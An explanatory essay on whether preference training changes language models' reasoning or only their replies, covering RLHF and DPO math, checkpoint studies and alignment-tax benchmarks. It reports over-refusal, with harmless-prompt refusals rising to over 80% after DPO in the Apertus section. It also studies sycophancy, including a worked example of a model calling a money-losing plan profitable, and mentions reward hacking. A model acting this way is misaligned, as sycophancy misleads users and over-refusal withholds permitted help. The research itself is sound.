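# Does preference training change how language models reason, or only what they say?

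## What preference training is and where its effects could lie

Preference training is the stage of building an AI assistant in which developers adjust a language model according to judgments of which answer to a question is better. It is a large part of why chat assistants are polite, readable and willing to help, and why they refuse some requests. Developers use it mostly to shape the style of answers and make them acceptable. It may also change how a model works through tasks the training never targeted, such as checking a proof, finding a bug or judging whether an argument is sound. Finding out whether it does requires knowing what the training rewards and where inside a model its effects could lie.

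### How developers make an assistant

An assistant begins as a base model, a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a first stage called pretraining. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because it extends the pattern of questions. Everything developers do to the model after pretraining is called post-training, which has three main kinds.

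Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rewards the model for reproducing example answers, token by token. The examples follow a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Preference training rewards an answer for being better, in some judge's view, than another answer to the same prompt. The judge may be a paid annotator, a user or another language model. As Lambert points out, the model learns from the comparison even if every answer is wrong. Verifiable-reward training (RLVR) rewards an answer that passes a check a program can run, such as whether a mathematical result matches the known one. One practical reason to choose RLVR, given in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), is that when every prompt allows such a check, developers don't need a learned model of quality, whose noise could overwhelm the training signal.

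These stages also differ in how much of a response the training signal covers. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) models SFT as fitting a joint distribution over prompts, reasoning and answers, and RLVR as using a reward that depends only on the prompt and the answer. SFT therefore teaches a model to imitate the written reasoning in its training examples, while RLVR rewards any response whose answer passes the check, whatever its reasoning. In preference training, the judgment covers whatever text the judge sees.

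The proportions vary a good deal. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI applied to Meta's Llama 3.1, used about a million example answers, about a million preference pairs and only about ten thousand prompts for RLVR.

### What preference training optimises

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the original form of preference training, developers first train a reward model on the pairs. This is a network that reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a score *r*(*x*, *y*); the larger the difference between two answers' scores, the more probable it is that a judge prefers the higher one. Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights. With π for the model in training and π_ref for the copy it started from, the objective is

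$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers the model writes. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and unrestrained optimisation will find bad answers that score well.

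Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pairs directly, without a reward model. It adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. The shift in an answer's probability from the starting model in effect serves as its score.

The reward in the objective depends on the answer, and the penalty compares probabilities of answers. Neither term refers to anything inside the network, but the updates can change weights at any depth. A higher score could therefore come from a change in the last step before the words appear or in the computation leading up to it, and the objective does not distinguish between them.

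### Looking inside a model

A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. The final activations determine the probabilities of the next token. A model represents something, such as whether a statement is false, if its activations vary with it in a regular way.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover such a property from the activations. An intervention changes the activations and measures the effect on the answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used both in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. Their probe used a "truthfulness direction", the difference between the average activations on true statements and on false ones. For the intervention, they recorded a model's activations on a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France"), ran the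 model on a false one about Seattle, and replaced one activation with its recorded counterpart. If this changed the model's verdict from false to true, that location carried some of the relevant knowledge.

### Four places where an effect could lie

Suppose a user writes excitedly that she is going to sell snack boxes at $30 each. Each box costs her $34 to buy and ship under a fixed contract. She expects to turn a profit once she has enough customers, and she asks whether the plan will make money. It won't, because she loses $4 on every box, and more customers mean a larger loss. If a model says so plainly before preference training but fails to say so afterwards, what did the training change?

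Preference training may change only a late decision about what to put in the reply. In that case, the model would still work out that the business idea loses money, but then decline to give financial advice, or praise the idea and only hint at the problem by suggesting a review of costs. The same model would answer correctly if asked for the profit per box.

The change could instead affect the readout, the step that turns information represented inside the model into an answer. For example, the activations may still represent that a plan loses money, but the model replies that it will be profitable because the readout now gives more weight to the user's hopes than to the arithmetic. The model then gives the wrong verdict, whereas a late decision would have withheld or softened the correct one. The distinction is not sharp, since both happen near the output.

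Preference training could also change the written reasoning. Many assistants write out steps before they answer, and each token they write becomes input for the next, so the text can affect the answer. After preference training, the model might write a paragraph about repeat customers and the growing market for snacks, never subtract 34 from 30, and base a favourable verdict on that paragraph. If training had already made the model favour this conclusion and it writes the text to argue for it, this is motivated reasoning. In that case, the same model might have got the answer right if it had replied at once.

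Finally, the training could have changed the internal computation that forms the representation. The layers would then combine price, cost and the user's tone without forming the representation "loses money", so the model would have nothing to withhold or misreport. This possibility best fits the description "preference training changed how the model reasons". The superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment mainly teaches format and style, implies that such changes should be rare.

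| Where the effect lies | Benchmarks | Behaviour | Written reasoning | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late decision | Steady, apart from refused questions | The right verdict returns when the user rewords the question | Finds the loss; the reply plays it down | Recover "loses money" as well as before |
| Readout | Steady on neutral questions, lower where the prompt contains a user's view | Wrong verdict when the user is hopeful | May find the loss, then contradict it | Recover "loses money" although the answer is wrong |
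| Written reasoning | Change mainly where the model writes steps first | The verdict changes when researchers remove or replace the steps | Lists the attractions, skips the subtraction | Right at the start, drifting as the text goes on |
| Internal computation | Lower even on neutral tasks, if the change is general | The error survives rewording | Wrong steps that lead smoothly to the wrong verdict | Recover "loses money" less well, or not at all |

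These are predictions for pure cases, and a real model could show a mixture. No single column is enough to distinguish the cases. A fall in benchmark scores after alignment training, known as an alignment tax, fits more than one row. If the internal computation goes wrong only when a user sounds hopeful, neutral benchmarks will miss the error, and rewording the question may well bring back the right verdict. An effect on the readout would look the same from outside.

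A probe may recover information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Nor does a successful probe prove that information was lost on the way to the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample, a hypothetical model that must choose between options A and B. It always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right, so it always picks A. A probe on the activations would be right wherever the model is wrong, but no information was lost, because B's output score still shows which option is correct.

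### Attributing an effect to one stage

Giving the same problems to a base model and the chat model its developer made from it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. The chat model has also been through SFT and usually RLVR, and it uses a chat format. The format alone can ruin the comparison. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when its prompts contained the chat template's markers, so the base model had to get plain text while the chat model got the template. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gives the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B prompts phrased like the base model's, which holds the phrasing fixed but still cannot separate one stage of post-training from another.

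The base model is not a clean starting point either. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of this fully open family of models deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of base training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that it cannot be ruled out that other recent base models were trained on the outputs of earlier language models, many of which had been through preference training.

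Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, help with the first problem. Researchers can compare a checkpoint from just before preference training, after SFT, with one from just after it. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 both come with these checkpoints. Averaging results across model families requires care, because the same label can refer to different training methods. The seven families in *Coopshift* (2026) each have a base, an SFT and an "aligned" checkpoint, but "aligned" means DPO in four of them, RLHF in InternLM2, and GRPO in DeepSeekMath. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use with verifiable rewards.

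Even with good checkpoints, studies disagree about whether preference training causes sycophancy, the shifting of an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want. The usual explanation is that it does, because judges like agreement. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every main checkpoint of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and a smaller model, SmolLM3. The SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, examined the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and found that it dropped correct answers under pressure 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after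 DPO.

The results conflict partly because the studies measure sycophancy differently. On the benchmark of Yang and colleagues closest to that test, Olmo 3 moved only from 60.5% to 63.8%, but the user's objections there escalated to arguments and citations, whereas Blank and colleagues averaged over eleven stock challenges of varying force. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, identify a deeper problem with any such rate. An answer flips only if the user's push exceeds the lead that the model's own answer had, so a model can flip less often merely because it has grown more confident. They also find that the term "sycophancy" covers two behaviours. Every base model they tested already deferred to claims placed in the prompt, while giving way to an objection in conversation was largely absent from base models and present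 in every post-trained checkpoint. Which stage "causes" sycophancy therefore depends in part on which behaviour one counts.

It is also hard to attribute a change between stages to a single cause, because the data, the prompts and the objective all change from SFT to DPO. Ravulapalli and Chadha call their own comparison of OLMo 2 checkpoints observational for this reason. Isolating the objective requires retraining the model, which Blank and colleagues did. Almost half of Olmo 3's preference pairs involve no judge. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the "chosen" answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the "rejected" one. DPO on this type of pair gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Plain SFT on the chosen answers in the preference data produced less than half of DPO's increase, which suggests that most of the increase comes from the contrast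 between the two answers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a search of the Olmo 3 pairs with probes and language-model judges that found little sign of sycophancy in the answers themselves.

Results for Tülu 3 support the same reading. In tests by Blank and colleagues, its official DPO stage slightly lowered the sycophancy rate, but the rate more than doubled when they retrained the model on pairs of answers from the two Qwen models. Whether preference training causes sycophancy therefore depends on which pairs of answers it uses.

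Retraining does not remove every confound. Yang and colleagues note that much SFT data now comes from frontier models that have already had preference training, so an effect that appears at the SFT stage may have begun with those models' preference data. The evidence also comes entirely from small open models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters in the comparisons above. The leading laboratories do not publish their full recipes, and several recent large models lack one distinct preference stage to test. Their developers train separate specialists, nine of them for Kimi K3 by Lambert's account, and distil them into one model.

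## Why training on outputs might or might not reach reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, developers often hide the reasoning from the judge during preference training. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1 to be helpful, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, to minimise "interference with the underlying reasoning process" (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). This prevents the reward model from penalising the reasoning directly, but the reward can still change the reasoning, as a short derivation shows.

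### How a score for the answer trains the reasoning

Suppose a model reads a prompt *x*, writes reasoning *z* and then writes an answer *y*, which gets a score *R*(*y*). The probability of the whole output is π(*z*|*x*) times π(*y*|*x*,*z*), so the expected reward is

$$J=\sum_{z,y}\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)\,R(y)$$

To raise *J*, the algorithm follows its gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases *J* fastest. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Therefore

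$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,z)\big)\big]$$

Following ∇log π(*z*|*x*) makes the reasoning *z* more probable, and following ∇log π(*y*|*x*,*z*) makes the answer *y* more probable given that reasoning. The same score multiplies both gradients, so when the judge scores an answer highly, the update also makes the reasoning that led to it more probable.

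The pressure on the reasoning depends on differences between the scores. Averaged over the reasoning the model writes, ∇log π(*z*|*x*) is zero. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this fact to show that subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the gradient unchanged. So if every line of reasoning led to liked answers equally often, the pressure on the reasoning would cancel out.

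Training on outputs can also reach reasoning through shared weights, because the same network writes both the answer and the reasoning. Even if developers dropped ∇log π(*z*|*x*) from the update, the changes that improve answers would alter weights the reasoning depends on. A model that learns to sound encouraging in its replies might start to sound encouraging in its reasoning too. The derivation does not give the size of this effect, which depends on how much computation answers and reasoning share.

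### A worked example

In the snack box example, the seller loses $4 on every box and hopes for a profit. Suppose that before preference training, the model reasons frankly half the time, subtracting the cost from the price, and agreeably the other half, dwelling on repeat customers and the growing market. The judge reads only the replies, giving 1 to those it likes and 0 to the rest. It likes 20% of the replies that follow frank reasoning and 80% of those that follow agreeable reasoning.

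The RLHF objective, with its penalty for drift, is maximized by multiplying the old probability of each output by exp(*R*/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, the probability of a liked reply (*R* = 1) is multiplied by e², about 7.39, before rescaling, and that of a disliked reply (*R* = 0) is multiplied by 1.

| Reasoning and reply | Before | Before × factor | After rescaling |
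|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, liked | 10% | 0.739 | 17.6% |
| Frank, disliked | 40% | 0.400 | 9.5% |
| Agreeable, liked | 40% | 2.956 | 70.5% |
| Agreeable, disliked | 10% | 0.100 | 2.4% |

The share of agreeable reasoning rises from 50% to about 73%, even though nobody scored the reasoning. After frank reasoning, the model also writes a liked reply 65% of the time, up from 20%, so it more often finds the loss in its reasoning and then plays it down in its reply.

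If both lines of reasoning led to liked replies equally often, both would grow by the same factor, and the agreeable share would stay at 50% even though the replies would change.

A restriction should therefore affect only what the model says when the model can comply equally well after any line of reasoning. For example, a model with a rule against giving financial advice can write "I can't advise on that" as easily after the subtraction as after thoughts about the market. Training with a judge who likes confident encouragement is different, because a model more readily calls a plan promising after reasoning that supports it. If this argument is right, training a model to refuse should disturb its reasoning less than training it to deny something or to agree.

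The calculation describes the optimum, and real training may stop short of it or take a different route. If the model quickly learns to write liked replies after frank reasoning too, the gap between the two lines narrows, which weakens the pressure on the reasoning. The example also treats the lines as separate entries in a table, so it leaves out how training on one can affect the other through shared weights.

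### What happens when the judge cannot see the reasoning

Experiments confirm that a model's hidden thoughts change in training even when a judge scores only the responses that follow them. In *Thinking LLMs* (2024), researchers at Meta and two universities had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, write eight outputs per instruction, each with a thought and a response. A judge model scored only the responses. The researchers then used DPO to train the model on the best and worst outputs, including the thoughts. After four rounds, the thoughts were 61% shorter when the prompt gave a general request to think, and 30% shorter when it asked for a draft and an evaluation of the draft.

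In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on about 7,500 conversational prompts. Their reward model, trained on preference data, also scored only the response. The thoughts of the Llama model they tracked grew longer. They then had another language model compare the thoughts of their best model with those of its SFT predecessor on 1,024 prompts. The SFT model tended to plan section by section and follow a checklist. After reinforcement learning, the model more often began with the constraints, grouped ideas into themes, and revised earlier parts of the plan.

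Thoughts could shrink in one experiment and grow in the other because the gradient reinforces whatever thoughts tend to precede highly rated responses, and which thoughts those are depends on the model, the prompts and the judge. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) treats thoughts as actions that earn no reward of their own. It predicts more generally that reinforcement learning will produce thinking when thinking first raises the expected reward of what comes after.

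Developers do not always hide the reasoning completely from the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model that normally reads only the final summary. But if the model being trained does not finish thinking within the limit, the reward model gets the whole unfinished text and usually gives it a low score, which penalises long thinking. DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning from the reward model for helpfulness but not from the one for harmlessness, which scored the entire output to catch harmful content in the reasoning too. Safety training of this kind puts direct pressure on what the model writes while it thinks.

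### Why the effect might still be small

The penalty for drift limits how far any of this can go, and its strength depends on β. In the worked example, raising β from 0.5 to 2 leaves the agreeable line at 57%, while lowering it to 0.1 lets the line reach 80%. Some developers set the penalty low. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.001 in R1's reinforcement learning, although that number is not directly comparable with β here because DeepSeek's algorithm rescales the rewards. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed drift without holding the model to its starting point.

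Preference training may also be too brief to change much. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs, none of them from reasoning questions. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, it used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better answers. But a small amount of data can still change how a model reasons, since 7,500 prompts were enough to change how Bhaskar and colleagues' models planned.

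Safety training offers more specific evidence for a shallow effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared aligned models with their unaligned counterparts, token by token, and found that they differed largely in the first few tokens of the output. An unaligned model made to begin with a refusal was about as safe as an aligned one, because it then carried on refusing. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. If a base model already continues a refusal once it has begun, training has little left to change in the later tokens, and the first updates of SFT or DPO concentrate on the opening.

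This supports the view that refusals sit near the output, in line with the worked example. But when a model writes its reasoning first, the opening tokens of its output are the start of that reasoning, so a small change there could lead to a different line of reasoning. Safety training is also not always shallow. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method that trains safety through the reasoning, and the resulting model differed from its starting point throughout its responses to safety prompts. It differed very little on general prompts, and its developers take this as a sign that its general reasoning was intact. That inference is reasonable, though an average over tokens can hide a few large changes at the points where the reasoning changes direction.

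### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a broader reason to expect little change. They held that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. Their evidence was LIMA, a model that became a capable assistant after SFT on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Later that year, Lin and colleagues got a base model to follow instructions with a well-designed prompt, without changing any weights.

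Both results mainly concern a chat assistant's style, and later work found that reasoning responds differently to training. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as more were added, and accuracy followed a power law. They also trained Llama-3-8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 mathematics examples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the mathematics model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the two models' responses to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time.

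The accuracy results are about SFT, so they do not show whether preference training improves or damages reasoning. The judge's verdicts are more directly relevant, because a judge who prefers a polished wrong answer to a plain right one gives the kind of reward that strengthens the wrong line of reasoning in the worked example.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested the hypothesis by giving a base model only the superficial part of what an aligned model had learned. This was enough to remove toxic and unsafe answers. It also raised accuracy on GSM, a math benchmark, from about 4% to 14%, but the model still fell short of the fully aligned one both there and on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found a similar division between form and function in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo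 2 model. A little SFT on structure alone taught the form of a reasoned answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning itself. However, that reinforcement learning used checks on correctness, which encourage sound reasoning in a way that a judge's preferences might not necessarily do.

Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure it by program length. The complexity of a task, for a target score δ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score. If the program may use a model's weights θ, it need only supply what the model lacks:

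$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The hypothesis then becomes that, for many hard tasks, this length is small given a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the exact minimum, but any program that works gives an upper bound. For SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3, the researchers found programs as small as 151 kilobytes that gave strong results on some of their tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. They also found that a pretrained model may need a program of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach its best performance, while a post-trained model needs far less. On this account, the model largely has the ability after pretraining, as Zhou and colleagues thought, but bringing it out can take a lot of information, which is consistent with the slow gains their critics observed.

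None of this settles whether preference training changes reasoning, because a change that takes little information can still have a large effect. In the worked example, both lines of reasoning exist before training. Moving the agreeable one from 50% to 73% takes only about 0.16 bits, measured as the divergence between the old and new mix, yet the model misses the loss far more often. If the hypothesis is right, preference training is unlikely to teach a model new ways to reason, but it could still change which of its existing ways the model uses.

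### Do preferences work against careful reasoning?

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) starts from the same picture and reaches a pessimistic conclusion. It treats a base model as a set of fixed "circuits", or strategies for producing a response, and post-training as learning which circuit to use for which query. The judge reports only which of two responses is better, not by how much.

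Suppose a model must use one strategy for ten problems because it cannot tell in advance which one is hard. A direct strategy solves nine and fails on the hard one. A careful strategy, which includes checking steps and backtracking from suspected errors, solves all ten but produces longer answers. If a short correct answer scores 1, a long correct answer 0.95 and a wrong answer 0, the careful strategy averages 0.95 and the direct strategy 0.90. But the direct strategy wins nine of the ten comparisons, so training that counts wins will select it.

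Zhao and colleagues treat this as a voting problem in which queries are the voters and circuits are the candidates. A robust strategy is like a compromise candidate who would serve everyone well but is few voters' first choice. They prove that for any base model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is some objective on which the trained model falls short of the best reachable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits. The proof already assumes unlimited, error-free comparisons, so more data would not help. Its only requirement is that possible queries far outnumber circuits and internal representations, so that the model cannot learn the ideal circuit for each query.

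To connect the theorem with reasoning, they looked at backtracking in DeepSeek-R1 and found that most of it corrected no error. It works as a general precaution, which takes extra work on every problem and helps on a few. They then collected pairs of correct solutions to the same problem, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to act as a human annotator. On problems from the MATH dataset, it chose the solution without backtracking 78% of the time under standard annotation instructions and 94% under minimal ones. On LiveBench, a broader benchmark, the figures were 52% and 70%. Each pair compared the shortest direct solution with the longest one that used backtracking. When the pairs instead used the shortest solution of each kind, Gemini still chose the direct one more often under the standard instructions, 72% of the time on MATH and 56% on LiveBench.

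The theorem concerns a worst case, so it shows that preference data can mislead training badly, not that it usually does. It also assumes that comparisons are the only training signal, but real pipelines often include others. R1's final stage combined preference rewards with checks on mathematics and code, and its safety reward model learned from labels on single responses. Zhao and colleagues themselves point out that a small number of actual scores would remove most of the loss. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives a parallel proof that comparisons alone cannot reliably pick out the best model, and reports that training improved when data on the strength of each preference was added.

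Even comparisons may carry some information about how strongly judges prefer one answer, if judges are more consistent when the difference is large. A wrong answer would then lose almost every time, while a wordy correct one would lose only most of the time, so a reward model could learn that the wrong answer is much worse. Zhao and colleagues accept that this works under one common model of judges' errors, but they show that it fails under another and doubt that real errors are so informative.

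The backtracking test has narrower limits. Its annotator was a language model, and both solutions in each pair were correct, which removes the main benefit of backtracking. The test therefore measures how much judges penalise visible caution, but leaves out the cases in which caution corrects the answer. The annotator also read the whole solution. Where developers hide the reasoning, a judge cannot penalise backtracking directly, and the gradient will favour it if it leads to answers the judge prefers. The results of Bhaskar and colleagues suggest this, since a preference reward on the response alone made planning more iterative. Their models also held steady or improved on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, although those trained to think did little better there than those trained without thinking. The argument of Zhao and colleagues is most convincing for training in which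 judges read the reasoning along with the answer and nothing else checks whether the answer is right.

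## Benchmark scores before and after training

If preference training damages reasoning, a model should fail tests afterwards that it could pass before. The oldest way to study the question is to look for such failures by running a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers, before and after training. Researchers call any fall in the score an alignment tax.

### The alignment tax from GPT-3 to GPT-4

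*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) tested whether making a model helpful, honest and harmless would reduce its ability. It tried mild methods, such as a long prompt showing how a good assistant behaves, and found no loss in large models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found clear losses in InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF. RLHF made the model worse at reading comprehension, at picking the sensible continuation of a passage, and at translating French into English. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model did not fix this. Continuing to train on ordinary pretraining text during RLHF removed much of the loss, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and reading comprehension.

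With GPT-4, preference training no longer seemed to lower average scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives averages for the multiple-choice parts of a set of human exams of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF. That comparison covers everything OpenAI did after pretraining, and a flat average can hide gains and losses on particular exams. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), by Yong Lin and colleagues, still found losses in a smaller open model with 3 billion parameters. They found that averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better compromise between alignment and retained abilities than the other remedies they tried.

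### Apertus 1.5, stage by stage

None of these studies separates the stages of a modern pipeline, in which preference training often follows RLVR. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) tested the two Apertus 1.5 models after SFT, after RLVR and after DPO. The models have 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Swiss public institutions led by ETH Zurich and EPFL released them with their data, code and checkpoints. After DPO, the smaller model also went through a short stage that trained it to follow the Apertus charter, a published statement of principles.

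The developers used 37 benchmarks to guide their choices and held out six others that they never consulted when selecting a checkpoint. The held-out benchmarks matter because developers who adjust a training recipe until certain scores rise will partly fit it to those tests.

The table shows each model's score on selected tests after SFT, in percent, followed by the change in points from each later stage. All scores were measured with the models' thinking mode off. GSM8K and the two MATH tests contain the mathematics problems described earlier, and GSM8K-Platinum is a corrected edition of GSM8K. BBH is a collection of hard reasoning puzzles, ACPBench tests planning, and mLogiQA has logic questions in several languages. MMLU-Pro and AGIEval draw on academic subjects and human exams, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each.

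| | 8B: score after SFT | RLVR | DPO | Charter | 70B: score after SFT | RLVR | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Development* | | | | | | | |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | +2.5 | +1.2 | −2.1 | 78.6 | +6.1 | +0.1 |
| MATH | 35.2 | +4.5 | +4.9 | −3.2 | 38.0 | +7.8 | +7.0 |
| MATH-500 | 43.2 | +3.8 | +7.2 | −4.0 | 44.2 | +12.0 | +7.0 |
| BBH | 67.9 | +1.2 | +2.0 | −2.9 | 72.4 | +2.8 | −8.5 |
| ACPBench | 26.1 | +5.1 | +6.7 | −0.8 | 38.3 | +11.4 | +13.9 |
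| MMLU-Pro | 40.1 | +2.9 | +6.4 | −0.2 | 46.3 | −1.9 | +12.5 |
| Average of all 37 | 47.3 | +2.0 | +5.5 | +0.2 | 52.2 | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| *Held out* | | | | | | | |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 76.5 | +1.5 | +1.6 | −1.4 | 84.6 | +2.5 | −3.8 |
| GPQA | 29.5 | +0.2 | +1.5 | −4.4 | 32.8 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| AGIEval | 33.1 | +1.8 | +10.0 | +0.6 | 38.1 | +11.0 | +1.4 |
| mLogiQA | 35.4 | +2.1 | −2.3 | −0.1 | 41.5 | −2.5 | +5.5 |
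| Average of all 6 | 48.2 | +2.0 | +2.4 | −0.9 | 53.2 | +2.5 | +0.7 |

DPO raised average scores in both the small and the large model. In Xu and colleagues' grouping of the development tests, mathematics rose by 4.1 points in the small model and 4.8 in the large one, and reasoning rose by 2.6 and 2.7. The average across all development tests rose by 5.5 and 5.9 points, compared with 2.4 and 0.7 on the held-out tests. Fitting to the development tests may explain some of that gap, but the development group also includes chat, tool use and agreement with the charter, where DPO helped a great deal.

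The large model's BBH score fell by 8.5 points with DPO, and by 10.3 points (from 75.4% to 65.1%) with thinking switched on, which looks very much like an alignment tax. The small model gained on the same test. The large model's GSM8K-Platinum score also fell, by 3.8 points, but its GSM8K score barely moved. The two tests share most of their questions, so the GSM8K-Platinum drop may reflect how the test was run more than a change in arithmetic ability. The BBH drop is harder to dismiss. It could mean that the model reasons worse about such puzzles, or that it now phrases its answers in a way the marking program misses, and the scores alone can't settle which.

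The DPO prompts included mathematics, code and reasoning problems, so the gains do not show that preferences about style improve reasoning as a side effect. The 8B model wrote twelve answers to each prompt, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored them for helpfulness, and DPO trained the 8B model on the best and the worst. A judge that can solve the problem will tend to rate a correct solution as more helpful than an incorrect one, so its scores partly reward correctness. The 70B model also went through an earlier round that used answers from 24 other models, some of them much larger than itself, so it could also learn better solutions from them.

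Two side effects of DPO would raise scores even if the model's reasoning were no better. RLVR had shortened the large model's replies on chat benchmarks to an average of 253 tokens, and the first round of DPO lengthened them to 495. With thinking off, a longer reply leaves more room to write out the steps. This would help explain why DPO raised MATH scores less with thinking on (3.5 points for the small model and 4.5 for the large one) than with it off (4.9 and 7.0). Outputs that degenerate into repetition also rarely reach the right answer, and DPO cut their share from 10.6% after RLVR to 3.3% for the large model.

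While the mathematics scores rose, the models also refused far more harmless prompts. Xu and colleagues tested them on the hard subset of OR-Bench, which consists of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The small model refused 3.6% of them after SFT and 81.5% after the alignment stages, and the large model went from 2.9% to 67.6%. Most of the increase came with DPO, although RLVR had already raised the large model's rate to 24.7%. Some of these prompts are reasonable to refuse, so the trend is more informative than the final level. The increase in refusals alongside rising mathematics scores is consistent with a change in the late decision about what to put in the reply.

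### The charter stage

The small model's last stage is a useful test because it was narrow. The model answered 8,354 safety-related prompts, and a judge commented on how each answer could follow the charter more closely. The model then learned to give its own tokens the probabilities it would have given them if it had seen the comments. The data contained no mathematics problems, and the stage lasted only 117 steps at a very low learning rate. This method is related to preference training, but it uses written criticism instead of comparisons.

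Agreement with the charter rose by 9.9 points after training. With thinking off, accuracy fell by 2.1 points on GSM8K, 3.2 on MATH, 4.0 on MATH-500 and 2.9 on BBH. With thinking on, it rose by 2.0 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MATH and 0.6 on BBH, and fell by 0.8 on MATH-500. If training had damaged the computation behind mathematics in general, at least some of the harm should persist when the model thinks first, unless the extra steps made up for it. A change in how the model writes direct answers fits the pattern better. GPQA accuracy also fell from 31.2% to 26.8% with thinking off, but both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

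The same stage seemed to do more damage to the 70B model, mostly in mathematics, so the developers left it out of the release. They later traced the loss to a mismatch in the tokenizer's configuration between the DPO run and the charter run. Once they fixed this, the stage left most abilities unchanged, with coding up 1.1% and chat down 1.2%. The first scores alone would have looked like a clear case of an alignment tax.

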